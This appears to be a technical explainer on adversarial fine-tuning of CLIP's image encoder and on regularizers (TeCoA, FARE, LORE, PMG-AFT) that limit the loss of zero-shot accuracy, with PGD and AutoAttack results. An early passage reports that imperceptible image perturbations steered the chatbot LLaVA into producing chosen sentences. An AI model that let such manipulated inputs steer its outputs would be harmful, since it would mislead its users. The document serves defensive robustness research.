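# Regularizers that preserve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy during adversarial fine-tuning

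## Why does making CLIP robust lower its accuracy on ordinary images?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Pictures and texts with similar content get similar lists. To classify an image, a user writes the name of each category they choose as a short text, and CLIP picks the text whose list is closest to the image's. Zero-shot accuracy is the accuracy of this procedure on datasets not used in any fine-tuning, with text prompts as the only description of the classes.

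CLIP is also easy to fool. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute a change to a photograph that no viewer would notice but that makes CLIP misclassify it. Several chatbots that accept images share this weakness because they use CLIP's image encoder to process them. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked one such chatbot, LLaVA, by altering images to make it produce a chosen sentence. They tested six sentences, with 25 images for each. When LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder, it produced the chosen sentence in all 150 cases, including advice to sell one's stocks in response to a picture of a train.

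The usual way to make CLIP robust is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training the image encoder on images that an attack program alters during training. The encoder becomes harder to fool, but its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unmodified images, drops, often by ten points or more on datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Regularizers are additions to the training that limit this drop by keeping the new encoder close to the original. The cause of the drop determines what they have to correct.

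### Classification by comparison with texts

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. The image encoder f maps each image to a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder g maps each text to a vector in the same space. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training raises this similarity for each true pair and lowers it for every mismatched pair in the batch. A batch of N pairs has N² − N mismatched pairs, about a billion at this batch size.

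Nothing in that procedure fixes a list of categories. To classify an image x into K classes, the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and the prediction is the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(j | x) = exp( cos(f(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(f(x), g(tₖ)) / τ )

Here tⱼ is the prompt for class j, the sum runs over all K prompts, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues let the training itself adjust τ, starting from 0.07, and capped the scaling factor 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a lead of only 0.02 in cosine similarity multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Without the temperature the same lead would multiply them by 1.02. The temperature never changes which class comes first,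 but it changes the probabilities and hence any training loss that uses them. (Several papers on robust CLIP leave τ out of their formulas.)

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50. Adversarial fine-tuning can weaken this ability to classify images without task-specific training. Most robustness experiments use a small version of CLIP's image encoder, ViT-B/32, and some use a larger one, ViT-L/14.

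### Attacks within a pixel budget

An attack starts from an image x that the classifier gets right and searches for a nearby image z that it gets wrong. Work on CLIP mostly measures nearness by the largest change to any single pixel value, and requires ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ε is called the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each colour value change by at most 2. Schlarmann and colleagues describe changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think that a user paying close attention could notice changes of 4/255. CLIP's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and tiny changes to each can together move the embedding a long way if they all shift it in the same harmful direction.

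The standard way to find such a pattern is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. The attack begins at a random point within the budget around x. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has now left the budget goes back to the budget's edge; this is the projection. Then the cycle repeats, for a set number of rounds. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

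xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y) ) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class and L for the loss. With a budget of 2/255, a step of 1/255 and a start at x itself, a pixel value that the gradient pushes upward three times in a row ends two levels above its original value, since the projection cancels the third step.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think PGD was close to the best possible gradient-based attack. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from the small-image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. But they tested only their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD as commonly run could fail badly and make a weak defence look strong. One cause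 is the fixed step size. Another is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. When that probability is very near 1, the gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stops making progress. Multiplying the classifier's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. The first two are versions of an improved PGD that starts with a large step, halves it whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein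 ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy (accuracy on images modified by a stated attack within a stated budget) than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

CLIP's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the original model at a budget of 1/255. Averaged over 16 datasets, its robust accuracy was 17.38% against ten-step PGD and 1.74% against AutoAttack. On STL10, a set of ten everyday classes, it was 67.77% against PGD and 13.47% against AutoAttack. The vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein describe may be part of the reason, since CLIP's small temperature multiplies its scores by a large constant. The original CLIP has practically no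 robustness, but a PGD figure alone can make it look more robust than it is.

### Adversarial fine-tuning and TeCoA

Mądry and colleagues put robust training into a single formula with one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is a search for weights whose loss stays low even under that attack. If the whole expression were close to zero, no change within the budget could make the network misclassify such data. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training alternates between a few steps of PGD against the current weights and one update of the weights on the attacked images, treated as ordinary training images. The repeated attacks slow training. In the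 experiments of Wang and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 234 seconds without attacks and 551 with them.

Mao, Geng and colleagues brought this scheme to CLIP in *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, a paper at the ICLR conference of 2023. Their method goes by the name TeCoA, for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, and it is the baseline for almost everything that followed. For an attacked image z whose correct class is i, the loss is

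L = −log p(i | z)

with p the softmax over prompts from above. The prompts name the classes of the source dataset, that is, the dataset used for the fine-tuning. The text encoder stays frozen. The class embeddings are therefore fixed points in the space, and training moves only the image encoder, so that attacked images of dogs land near "a photo of a dog" and away from the other prompts.

Adversarial training ordinarily fits a classifier to class numbers and ignores the class names. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models of this kind, credits TeCoA with observing that this standard training ruins CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the alignment between images and texts. TeCoA's loss was new in that it includes the texts. Mao and colleagues tried it both with fine-tuning of the encoder and with visual prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights alone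 and learns extra values to add to its input. Fine-tuning was the better of the two when the loss used texts, and visual prompt tuning was better when it did not. They report an average gain in robust accuracy of 31 points over the original CLIP across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and Schlarmann and colleagues report that the original recipe trained ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on ImageNet, using plain stochastic gradient descent, two PGD steps per image and a perturbation budget of 1/255. This was a light recipe, and later groups changed most of its settings.

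Wang and colleagues trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet, a reduced set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, also at 1/255. Mean clean accuracy over 16 datasets, of which TinyImageNet itself is one, fell from 59.98% to 46.99%. In return, mean robust accuracy rose from 17.38% to 26.96% against ten-step PGD, and from 1.74% to 10.33% against AutoAttack. So a loss of 13 points on ordinary images bought a gain of nine or ten on attacked ones. (Anyone who recomputes the clean mean from the published table will get a slightly lower number. The entry for PCAM, a set of tissue images, repeats the one for Stanford Cars, evidently by a slip, and the stated mean comes out right if the true entry is about 54%.)

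### Where the accuracy goes

Fine-tuning causes some of the 13-point drop even without attacks. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on unmodified TinyImageNet images, mean clean accuracy fell by a little over five points, to 54.76%, which leaves nearly eight points for the attacks. The proportions differ widely between datasets. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell car models apart, accuracy dropped from 55.27% to 37.10% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.89% with TeCoA, so the attacks did no additional harm. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell by less than one point with ordinary fine-tuning and by almost 23 with TeCoA.

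Researchers have offered two explanations. The first, from Schlarmann and colleagues, is that TeCoA's loss compares each image only with the class prompts of the source dataset. An update that moves adversarial images of dogs closer to the dog prompt may also distort the position of images relative to every other text, without increasing the loss. For example, ImageNet has a class for sports cars but none for particular makes and years. If fine-tuning gives two makes of sports car the same embedding, the training loss need not rise, but accuracy on Stanford Cars falls sharply.

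The drift, Δr, is the difference between the fine-tuned encoder's output and the original encoder's, with embeddings scaled to length one. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) note in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that drift changes an image's similarity to a text with embedding s by the inner product of s and Δr. It therefore changes the difference between the image's similarities to two texts by the inner product of Δr and the difference between the texts' embeddings. The softmax depends only on these differences in similarity. With 200 classes, the differences between class embeddings span at most 199 of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32's embedding space. An image's embedding can rotate within the remaining 313 dimensions without affecting the TeCoA loss, while its similarities to other texts change. ImageNet's 1,000 prompts could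 in principle span the whole space, but the loss would still do little to limit drift in a direction that hardly separates any two ImageNet classes.

The results on ViT-L/14 fit this account fairly well. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA on ImageNet at 2/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, while the mean over 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell by only about one point on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same 1,000 classes, but by 28 points on Stanford Cars, 27 on a dataset of flower species, and more than 36 on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite pictures labeled by land use. We would expect this pattern if the damage fell on classes for which the training had no texts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because flower species lie close to one another in the embedding space, as do car models, so any disturbance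 would hurt them most.

Texts missing from the loss cannot fully explain the drop either. In the TinyImageNet experiment, TeCoA lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet itself from 56.03% to 48.83%, although every class had a prompt in the loss. The original TeCoA model shows a similar drop on ImageNet, where Schlarmann and colleagues measured 54.6%, against 62.2% for the CLIP it started from. The size of the attack budget also matters. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA on ImageNet at four budgets and averaged clean accuracy over 16 datasets. The mean was 65.60% for the original CLIP, and 56.31%, 49.20%, 42.87% and 37.45% after training at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. The prompts were the same in all four runs, so something about the attacks must explain why the drop grows from nine points to 28.

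Fine-tuning on a small dataset always moves a network away from its pretrained state. Wang and colleagues argue that attacked images move it further, because they lie far outside the range of ordinary images and the network must change more to classify them correctly. To check, they measured the relative L2 distance between the weights of the fine-tuned encoder and those of the original during training. This is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights, divided by the overall size of the original weights. The distance grew during both kinds of fine-tuning, but it grew more during adversarial fine-tuning than during ordinary fine-tuning. They call the result overfitting, since the network adapts to the source dataset at the expense of what it learned in pretraining.

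The measurement shows that large weight changes and lost accuracy occur together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other, since some weight changes barely affect a network's outputs while others of the same size ruin them. Another result in the same paper is evidence against distance being the cause. Wang and colleagues also trained TeCoA by visual prompt tuning, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed, so the distance is zero. Mean clean accuracy still fell to 28.50%, far below the 46.99% of full fine-tuning. Accuracy held up at 44.92% on TinyImageNet, but it dropped from 61.99% to 15.82% on the full ImageNet, most of whose classes had no prompt in the training. The system had overfitted severely to the source classes even though the encoder's weights hadn't changed. Distance in weight space is probably a symptom, and the harm lies in what the changed system outputs for images and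 texts outside the source dataset.

Training on attacked images forces a large change on the encoder, which grows with the attack budget, and the short list of class texts leaves much of that change unpenalized. Some of the accuracy drop on the source dataset may be unavoidable in a robust model, even if training uses the original encoder as a reference. The rest of the drop comes from missing constraints, which a frozen copy of the original encoder can supply.

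Four kinds of method can keep the fine-tuned encoder close to the original. The first acts on the weights, either by penalising their distance from the original values during training or by averaging the two sets of weights afterwards. Feature matching penalises the distance between the two encoders' image embeddings and needs no texts. Prediction matching penalises the difference between the two encoders' probabilities over a list of texts. The fourth penalises differences between the two encoders' attention maps, which record how strongly each region of an image agrees with a text embedding.

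## What happens when the encoder must keep the original's features?

Schlarmann and colleagues developed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), the version of feature matching that later work builds on, and compared it with TeCoA using the same source dataset and training settings.

### The FARE loss

Write f₀ for the frozen encoder and f for the encoder in training. For each training image x, the frozen encoder computes the embedding f₀(x), which serves as a target. An attack then looks for the image z within the perturbation budget whose embedding f(z) lies furthest from that target, and the weight update shortens the distance:

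L(x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖²

FARE's formula contains no class, label or prompt, so FARE could train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet only to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. Unlike FARE, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* relies on better texts. The attack in TeCoA's loss changes the image to make the correct class less probable, while the attack in FARE's loss changes it to move the embedding as far as possible, in any direction.

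The formula has no separate term for unmodified images, but it limits drift on them all the same. A change of zero is within any budget, so the clean image x is one of the candidates for z, and the maximum cannot be smaller than the value at x:

‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ L(x)

Suppose training brings the loss for an image down to 4. Then its clean embedding has drifted by at most 2, and every attacked version of the image also lands within 2 of the target, so no attack within the budget can move the new encoder's output more than 4 from its clean embedding. Lowering the loss therefore limits both the drift and the effect of attacks.

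This limit is weak while the loss is large, as it is at the start of training. Before any training, the clean drift is zero and the loss comes entirely from the attack. On 500 ImageNet images, attacks at 4/255 moved the original ViT-L/14's embeddings by an average squared distance of 903.8. Early in training, an update can therefore lower the loss even if the clean embeddings drift far, provided it brings the attacked embeddings closer to their targets.

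FARE also penalizes changes in an embedding's length, which don't affect zero-shot classification but can matter to a chatbot such as LLaVA. TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarities, which depend only on an embedding's direction, so doubling the length of one image's embedding and halving another's would change neither the loss nor any zero-shot prediction. LLaVA, however, passes the image encoder's unscaled outputs to a language model trained on outputs of the original lengths. FARE's loss is based on squared distance, so an embedding of length 10 that doubles in length without changing direction produces a loss of at least 100. FARE computes this loss on a single summary vector per image, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all parts of the image, taken from an earlier layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found that training on all the vectors needed more memory and brought no improvement.

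On the same 500 images, the mean squared drift of clean embeddings after training at 2/255 was 236.9 for TeCoA and 32.7 for FARE, which correspond to distances of about 15.4 and 5.7. Some of TeCoA's drift may be a change in the embeddings' length, which doesn't affect classification, so these figures probably overstate the difference that matters for zero-shot accuracy.

### How much drift a prediction can survive

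Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small drift keeps the similarities between images and texts nearly unchanged. For any image x and any text t with embedding g(t),

| cos(f(x), g(t)) − cos(f₀(x), g(t)) | ≤ min( 2/‖f₀(x)‖, 2/‖f(x)‖ ) · ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖

The proof scales both image embeddings and the text embedding to length one. The change in cosine is then the inner product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors, so it cannot exceed the length of that difference. The scaled image vectors can differ because of the drift itself and because their lengths before scaling were different. The difference in lengths is never larger than the drift, which gives the factor of 2.

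Suppose an embedding of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 to "a photo of a wolf". By the theorem, each cosine can change by at most 0.2 times the drift. In the worst case, the first falls and the second rises by that amount, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change only if 0.4 times the drift is less than 0.02. The drift must therefore stay below 0.05, or half a percent of the embedding's length. The measured drift of about 5.7 is more than a hundred times that. With that much drift, the theorem would guarantee a lead of 0.02 only for embeddings over 1,100 units long, far longer than CLIP's.

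FARE nevertheless keeps most of CLIP's accuracy, so the theorem is true but very loose. One reason is that it lets the two cosines move in opposite directions, but texts about dogs and wolves have similar embeddings, so their cosines mostly move together. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the drift turns the image embedding without changing its length, the lead changes by at most about 0.063 times the drift, and the prediction is safe up to a drift of 0.32. The lead changes this much only if the drift points exactly along the line from one prompt to the other. A drift of length 1 in a random direction in ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions would typically change the lead by about 0.003. Real drift is not random, so the change per unit of drift lies somewhere between 0.003 and 0.063.

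The theorem is useful because it holds for every text, including classes that nobody considered during training. FARE also penalises drift equally in every dimension of the embedding space, including those that TeCoA's loss leaves unconstrained. But the theorem applies to each image separately, so a small drift on the training images does not guarantee anything about other kinds of images.

### Clean accuracy recovered

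In their main experiment, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. They estimate that this took about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training. They then measured accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. The table gives the means in percent.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
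|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At a training budget of 2/255, TeCoA loses 13.1 points of clean accuracy, and FARE recovers 7.0 of them, or 53%. At 4/255, TeCoA loses almost 19 points and FARE again recovers about seven, so the share recovered falls to 37%.

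Keeping the original's features reduces robustness in some comparisons but not in others. With both methods trained at 2/255, FARE is level with TeCoA against attacks of the same size and 6.5 points behind against attacks of 4/255. With both trained at 4/255, FARE is ahead in every column. FARE loses less clean accuracy, so a developer can train it against larger attacks than TeCoA and end up with about the same clean accuracy. The most useful comparison may therefore be between FARE trained at 4/255 and TeCoA trained at 2/255, where FARE is 2.3 points more robust to attacks of 2/255 and 5.4 points more robust to attacks of 4/255.

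On ImageNet itself, however, TeCoA is more accurate than FARE. TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet's labels, reaches 80.2% on clean images and 62.3% under attack at 2/255, compared with 74.2% and 46.1% for FARE. Someone who only needs ImageNet's classes therefore has no reason to prefer FARE's feature matching.

The gains on other datasets are largest where TeCoA's short list of texts seemed to do the most harm. On Stanford Cars, accuracy is 77.9% for CLIP, 50.1% for TeCoA and 70.5% for FARE, all at 2/255, so FARE recovers almost three quarters of the loss. On the flower species it recovers more than two thirds. On EuroSAT, the satellite pictures, it recovers nothing. CLIP scores 62.6% there, TeCoA 26.1% and FARE 25.4%, and after training at 4/255 FARE is four points below TeCoA. The likeliest reason is that FARE limits drift only on ImageNet photographs, and satellite pictures look nothing like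 them. EuroSAT is also unusually fragile. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuned CLIP on unmodified TinyImageNet images, and its EuroSAT accuracy fell from 42.59% to 27.64% without a single attack in the training. (The tissue images of PCAM might have served as a second test of unfamiliar pictures, but CLIP itself gets only 52.0% there on a two-class task.)

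With the smaller ViT-B/32 and a training budget of 1/255, FARE recovers 67% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses. Clean accuracy is 64.1% for CLIP, 53.1% for TeCoA as Schlarmann and colleagues trained it, and 60.5% for FARE. Robust accuracy at 1/255 is again nearly equal, at 38.2% for TeCoA and 38.0% for FARE, but at 2/255, beyond the training budget, FARE again falls behind, with 20.1% against 26.6%. TeCoA's loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, and that extra margin may help against larger attacks. FARE's loss is lowest when the margin matches the original CLIP's.

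Training settings matter as much as some of these differences between methods. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's learning rate tenfold for a ViT-B/32 trained at 4/255, mean clean accuracy fell from 48.6% to 44.4%, while robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 21.9% to 23.8%. A low learning rate also keeps an encoder close to its starting point. The exact form of the distance hardly mattered, since summing absolute differences instead of squared ones gave the same mean clean accuracy of 48.6%.

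FARE's advantage over TeCoA is larger in LLaVA, as one would expect if embedding length matters there. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder without retraining the rest and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. On clean images, the average was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 61.6 with TeCoA and 71.1 with FARE, both trained at 2/255. Under attack at 2/255, the averages fell to 2.3, 28.3 and 33.2, respectively. They also tested attacks meant to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, which had succeeded in all 150 cases with the original CLIP. With TeCoA or FARE, none succeeded at 2/255. At 4/255, they succeeded in five cases with TeCoA and three with FARE when the encoders had trained at 2/255, and in none when they had trained at 4/255.

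### Sensitivity to small pixel changes

Xing and colleagues did not find the tie in robustness. They trained models with both methods on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and tested them on 16 other datasets. FARE's mean clean accuracy was 51.02%, against 40.25% for TeCoA and 61.51% for the original CLIP, so FARE again recovered about half of the accuracy TeCoA lost. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, however, FARE scored 20.00% and TeCoA 26.54%. FARE was also less robust when the models were trained and attacked at 4/255, scoring 3.67% against TeCoA's 10.03%.

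To explain this, Xing and colleagues measured how strongly each encoder reacts to random noise. They added a small random amount n to every pixel value of a clean image and computed

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

A τ of 0.2 means the noise moved the embedding by a fifth of its length. They report that adversarial fine-tuning lowers τ by orders of magnitude, and they consider this the main way it makes CLIP robust. FARE's τ stays higher than TeCoA's. In their account, FARE preserves more of the original encoder's response to fine detail, which helps on clean images but which attacks also exploit.

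The idea is plausible, and a further experiment supports it. Xing and colleagues propose a defence that alters each incoming image once more at test time to push its embedding away from its original position, which tends to undo an attack. The defence relies on an encoder that still responds to small changes. It raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.00% to 33.85%, but TeCoA's only from 26.54% to 29.06%, while lowering clean accuracy by about one point or less. These figures assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and the paper describes how one who did might break it.

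Sensitivity to random noise is still an indirect measure of robustness. The same paper shows that small noise changes the embeddings of attacked images, which the original CLIP gets wrong, less than those of clean images, so a stable embedding can be a wrong one. The account also can't be complete, because FARE outperforms TeCoA in the ViT-L/14 results after training at 4/255. The training recipes differ in ways that may matter. Xing and colleagues used two PGD steps per training image at 1/255, while Schlarmann and colleagues used ten, and a weak training attack could hurt FARE in particular. At the start of training, the distance in FARE's loss is at its minimum of zero at the clean image, so the gradient there is also zero. An attack that starts there has no gradient to follow, and one that starts from a random point nearby begins with a weak gradient. This matters little with ten steps,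 but with two it could leave much of the training attack ineffective.

### Closeness as a constraint

FARE has no setting that controls clean drift separately from robustness. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali et al., 2025) tracked clean accuracy during FARE training and found that it dropped sharply in the first steps, most of all at large perturbation budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255. During these steps, the loss is too large to limit clean drift.

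An obvious remedy is to add a second penalty, λ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖², with a fixed weight λ. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of weights and found the trade-off steep, with each gain in robustness costing a lot of clean accuracy. Their own method, LORE (Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings), keeps FARE's loss and turns closeness on clean images into a condition:

minimise E[ max over δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]
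subject to ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖f₀(x)‖² for almost every image x

Here ρ limits the squared drift to a fraction of the embedding's squared length. With ρ = 0.1, the value in most of the ViT-B/32 runs, an embedding of length 10 may drift by up to about 3.2.

Neural networks cannot satisfy such a condition exactly, so LORE approximates it with a weight λ(x) that changes during training and differs between images. For each batch, PGD first produces the attacked images. The encoder then takes five update steps to reduce the sum of FARE's distance and λ(x) times the amount by which the clean drift exceeds its allowance. One further step then raises λ(x) for images over the allowance and lowers it for the rest. A small two-layer network computes λ(x) from the frozen embedding, so similar images get similar weights. The weights are high early in training, when FARE's clean accuracy collapses. Khodabandeh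 and colleagues also tried a single weight for all images, which enforces the condition only on average. This gave about the same clean accuracy but clearly lower robust accuracy.

They show that no cosine similarity changes by more than 2√ρ, a guarantee much like FARE's theorem. At ρ = 0.1 this bound is 0.63, which is too large to protect any prediction. Protecting the lead of 0.02 in the example above would require ρ below 0.000025. The condition may still help in practice, but the bound cannot explain why.

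At every budget, LORE beat the FARE models that Khodabandeh and colleagues trained for comparison, with ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and tested on the same 13 zero-shot datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues had also published ViT-B/32 results for FARE at two of these budgets, using the same datasets and the same two attacks. The table compares the three sets of results, in percent.

| Training budget | Model | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
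|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | FARE, comparison run | 60.0 | 35.6 | 17.0 | 1.8 |
| 1/255 | FARE, original run | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| 1/255 | LORE | 60.5 | 38.7 | 20.8 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | FARE, comparison run | 44.7 | 37.2 | 30.1 | 18.2 |
| 4/255 | FARE, original run | 48.6 | not given | 33.7 | 21.9 |
| 4/255 | LORE | 50.2 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 22.5 |

LORE scores 5.5 points higher than the comparison runs on clean images at 4/255 and more than four points higher under attack. Its lead over the original FARE runs at 4/255 is smaller, at 1.6 points on clean images and about one point under attack, and it almost disappears at 1/255. The two sets of measurements are not perfectly comparable, since CLIP scores 59.8% on ImageNet in one and 62.2% in the other, but CLIP's mean over the 13 datasets is nearly the same, at 64.0% and 64.1%.

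The number of weight updates could account for much of this. The original FARE recipe used batches of 128 images, so two passes through ImageNet came to about 20,000 updates. Khodabandeh and colleagues used batches of 448 on each processor. If all eight of their processors shared the work and FARE made its usual one update per batch, two passes came to only about 700 updates. LORE had the same number of passes but made five updates per batch, and in their own tests, more updates per batch improved both clean and robust accuracy. They also report that LORE often reached a given robust accuracy in less training time than FARE. This is a practical advantage, but it may come from using each slow-to-compute attack for five updates rather than from the constraint.

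The case for the constraint is stronger at large budgets, where FARE's early collapse is worst. After training at 10/255, clean accuracy was 28.0% for FARE and 41.2% for LORE. LORE also helped with DINOv2, an image encoder with no paired text encoder. ImageNet accuracy for its small version, trained at 8/255, was 55.1% with FARE and 75.1% with LORE. No original FARE runs exist at these budgets to check the comparison against, but gaps of 13 and 20 points are harder to attribute to training settings alone. The evidence that a constraint beats a well-trained FARE is weak at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, which are common in work on CLIP.

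### Other variants

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) also trains without labels, but it uses a Siamese design, in which one network processes two versions of the same image and learns to produce similar outputs for both. It does not need large batches. The paper reports robust zero-shot classification accuracy 3.4% higher on average than that of earlier robust CLIP models. For captioning on COCO under attacks of 8/255, it reports a gain of up to 7.6 points in CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with human ones. Targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded in every case with the original CLIP and in none with Sim-CLIP. These figures measure robustness and do not show how much clean zero-shot accuracy the design preserves. Unlike FARE's target, agreement between two outputs of one network does not by itself tie either output to the original embedding.

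The FARE loss has also carried over to image encoders larger than ViT-L/14 and to text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, and then to CLIP's text encoder. For text, the attack changes characters in a sentence, and training pulls the embedding of the altered sentence towards the frozen encoder's embedding of the original. When an attacker could change one character, accuracy at sorting news items by topic rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. Accuracy on images dropped only slightly, as long as the training attacks could not create new English words. Without that restriction, clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, possibly because changing a letter can turn one word into another, and training then gives similar embeddings to two texts that should have different ones.

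TeCoA performs better on the source dataset, and FARE performs better on everything else. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines them in a method called CARE. It starts three networks from the same pretrained image encoder, one for TeCoA's text-based training, one for FARE's image-based training and a third for the combined model, and aligns their embeddings to keep them consistent.

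## What happens when the encoder must keep the original's predictions?

Prediction matching penalises a change in an image's embedding only if it alters the probabilities over a list of texts, whereas feature matching penalises every change, even one that affects no classification. Prediction matching therefore gives the encoder more room to adapt, but its protection of zero-shot accuracy depends on the list, which usually contains only the class prompts of the source dataset.

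Wang and colleagues built their own method on prediction matching. They call it PMG-AFT, for pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning.

### The three terms of PMG-AFT

PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two penalties. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σⱼ Pⱼ · log( Pⱼ / Qⱼ )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Write x for a clean training image, z for its attacked version and i for its correct class. Let p stand for the probabilities from the encoder in training and p₀ for those from the frozen encoder. The loss for one image is

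L = −log pᵢ(z) + α · D( p(z) ‖ p₀(z) ) + β · D( p(z) ‖ p(x) )

The label term, −log pᵢ(z), is TeCoA's cross-entropy. PGD produces z by maximising only this term, and it always attacks the encoder being trained.

The frozen-model term, weighted by α, penalises any difference between the two encoders' predictions on the same attacked image. It doesn't use the label, so it pulls the fine-tuned encoder towards the frozen encoder's prediction even when that prediction is wrong.

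The consistency term, weighted by β, uses only the encoder being trained and penalises differences between its predictions for the attacked and the clean image. TRADES, a well-known method for training robust classifiers, uses a similar penalty. The term cannot by itself preserve anything of the original encoder, because an encoder that gave the same probabilities for every image would have zero penalty.

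In a supplement, Wang and colleagues argue that the frozen-model term maximises the mutual information between the two encoders' predictions. Halfway through, their derivation replaces a cross-entropy with a joint entropy, which is a different quantity, so the case for the term has to come from the experiments.

### Gains from each term

Wang and colleagues added the two penalties, with different weights, to their TeCoA training of ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the same 16 datasets, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD. The original CLIP's mean clean accuracy is 59.98%.

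| Frozen-model weight α | Consistency weight β | Clean | Attacked at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TeCoA) | 0 | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28 | 28.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 57.20 | 29.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.72 | 30.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.72 | 32.04 |
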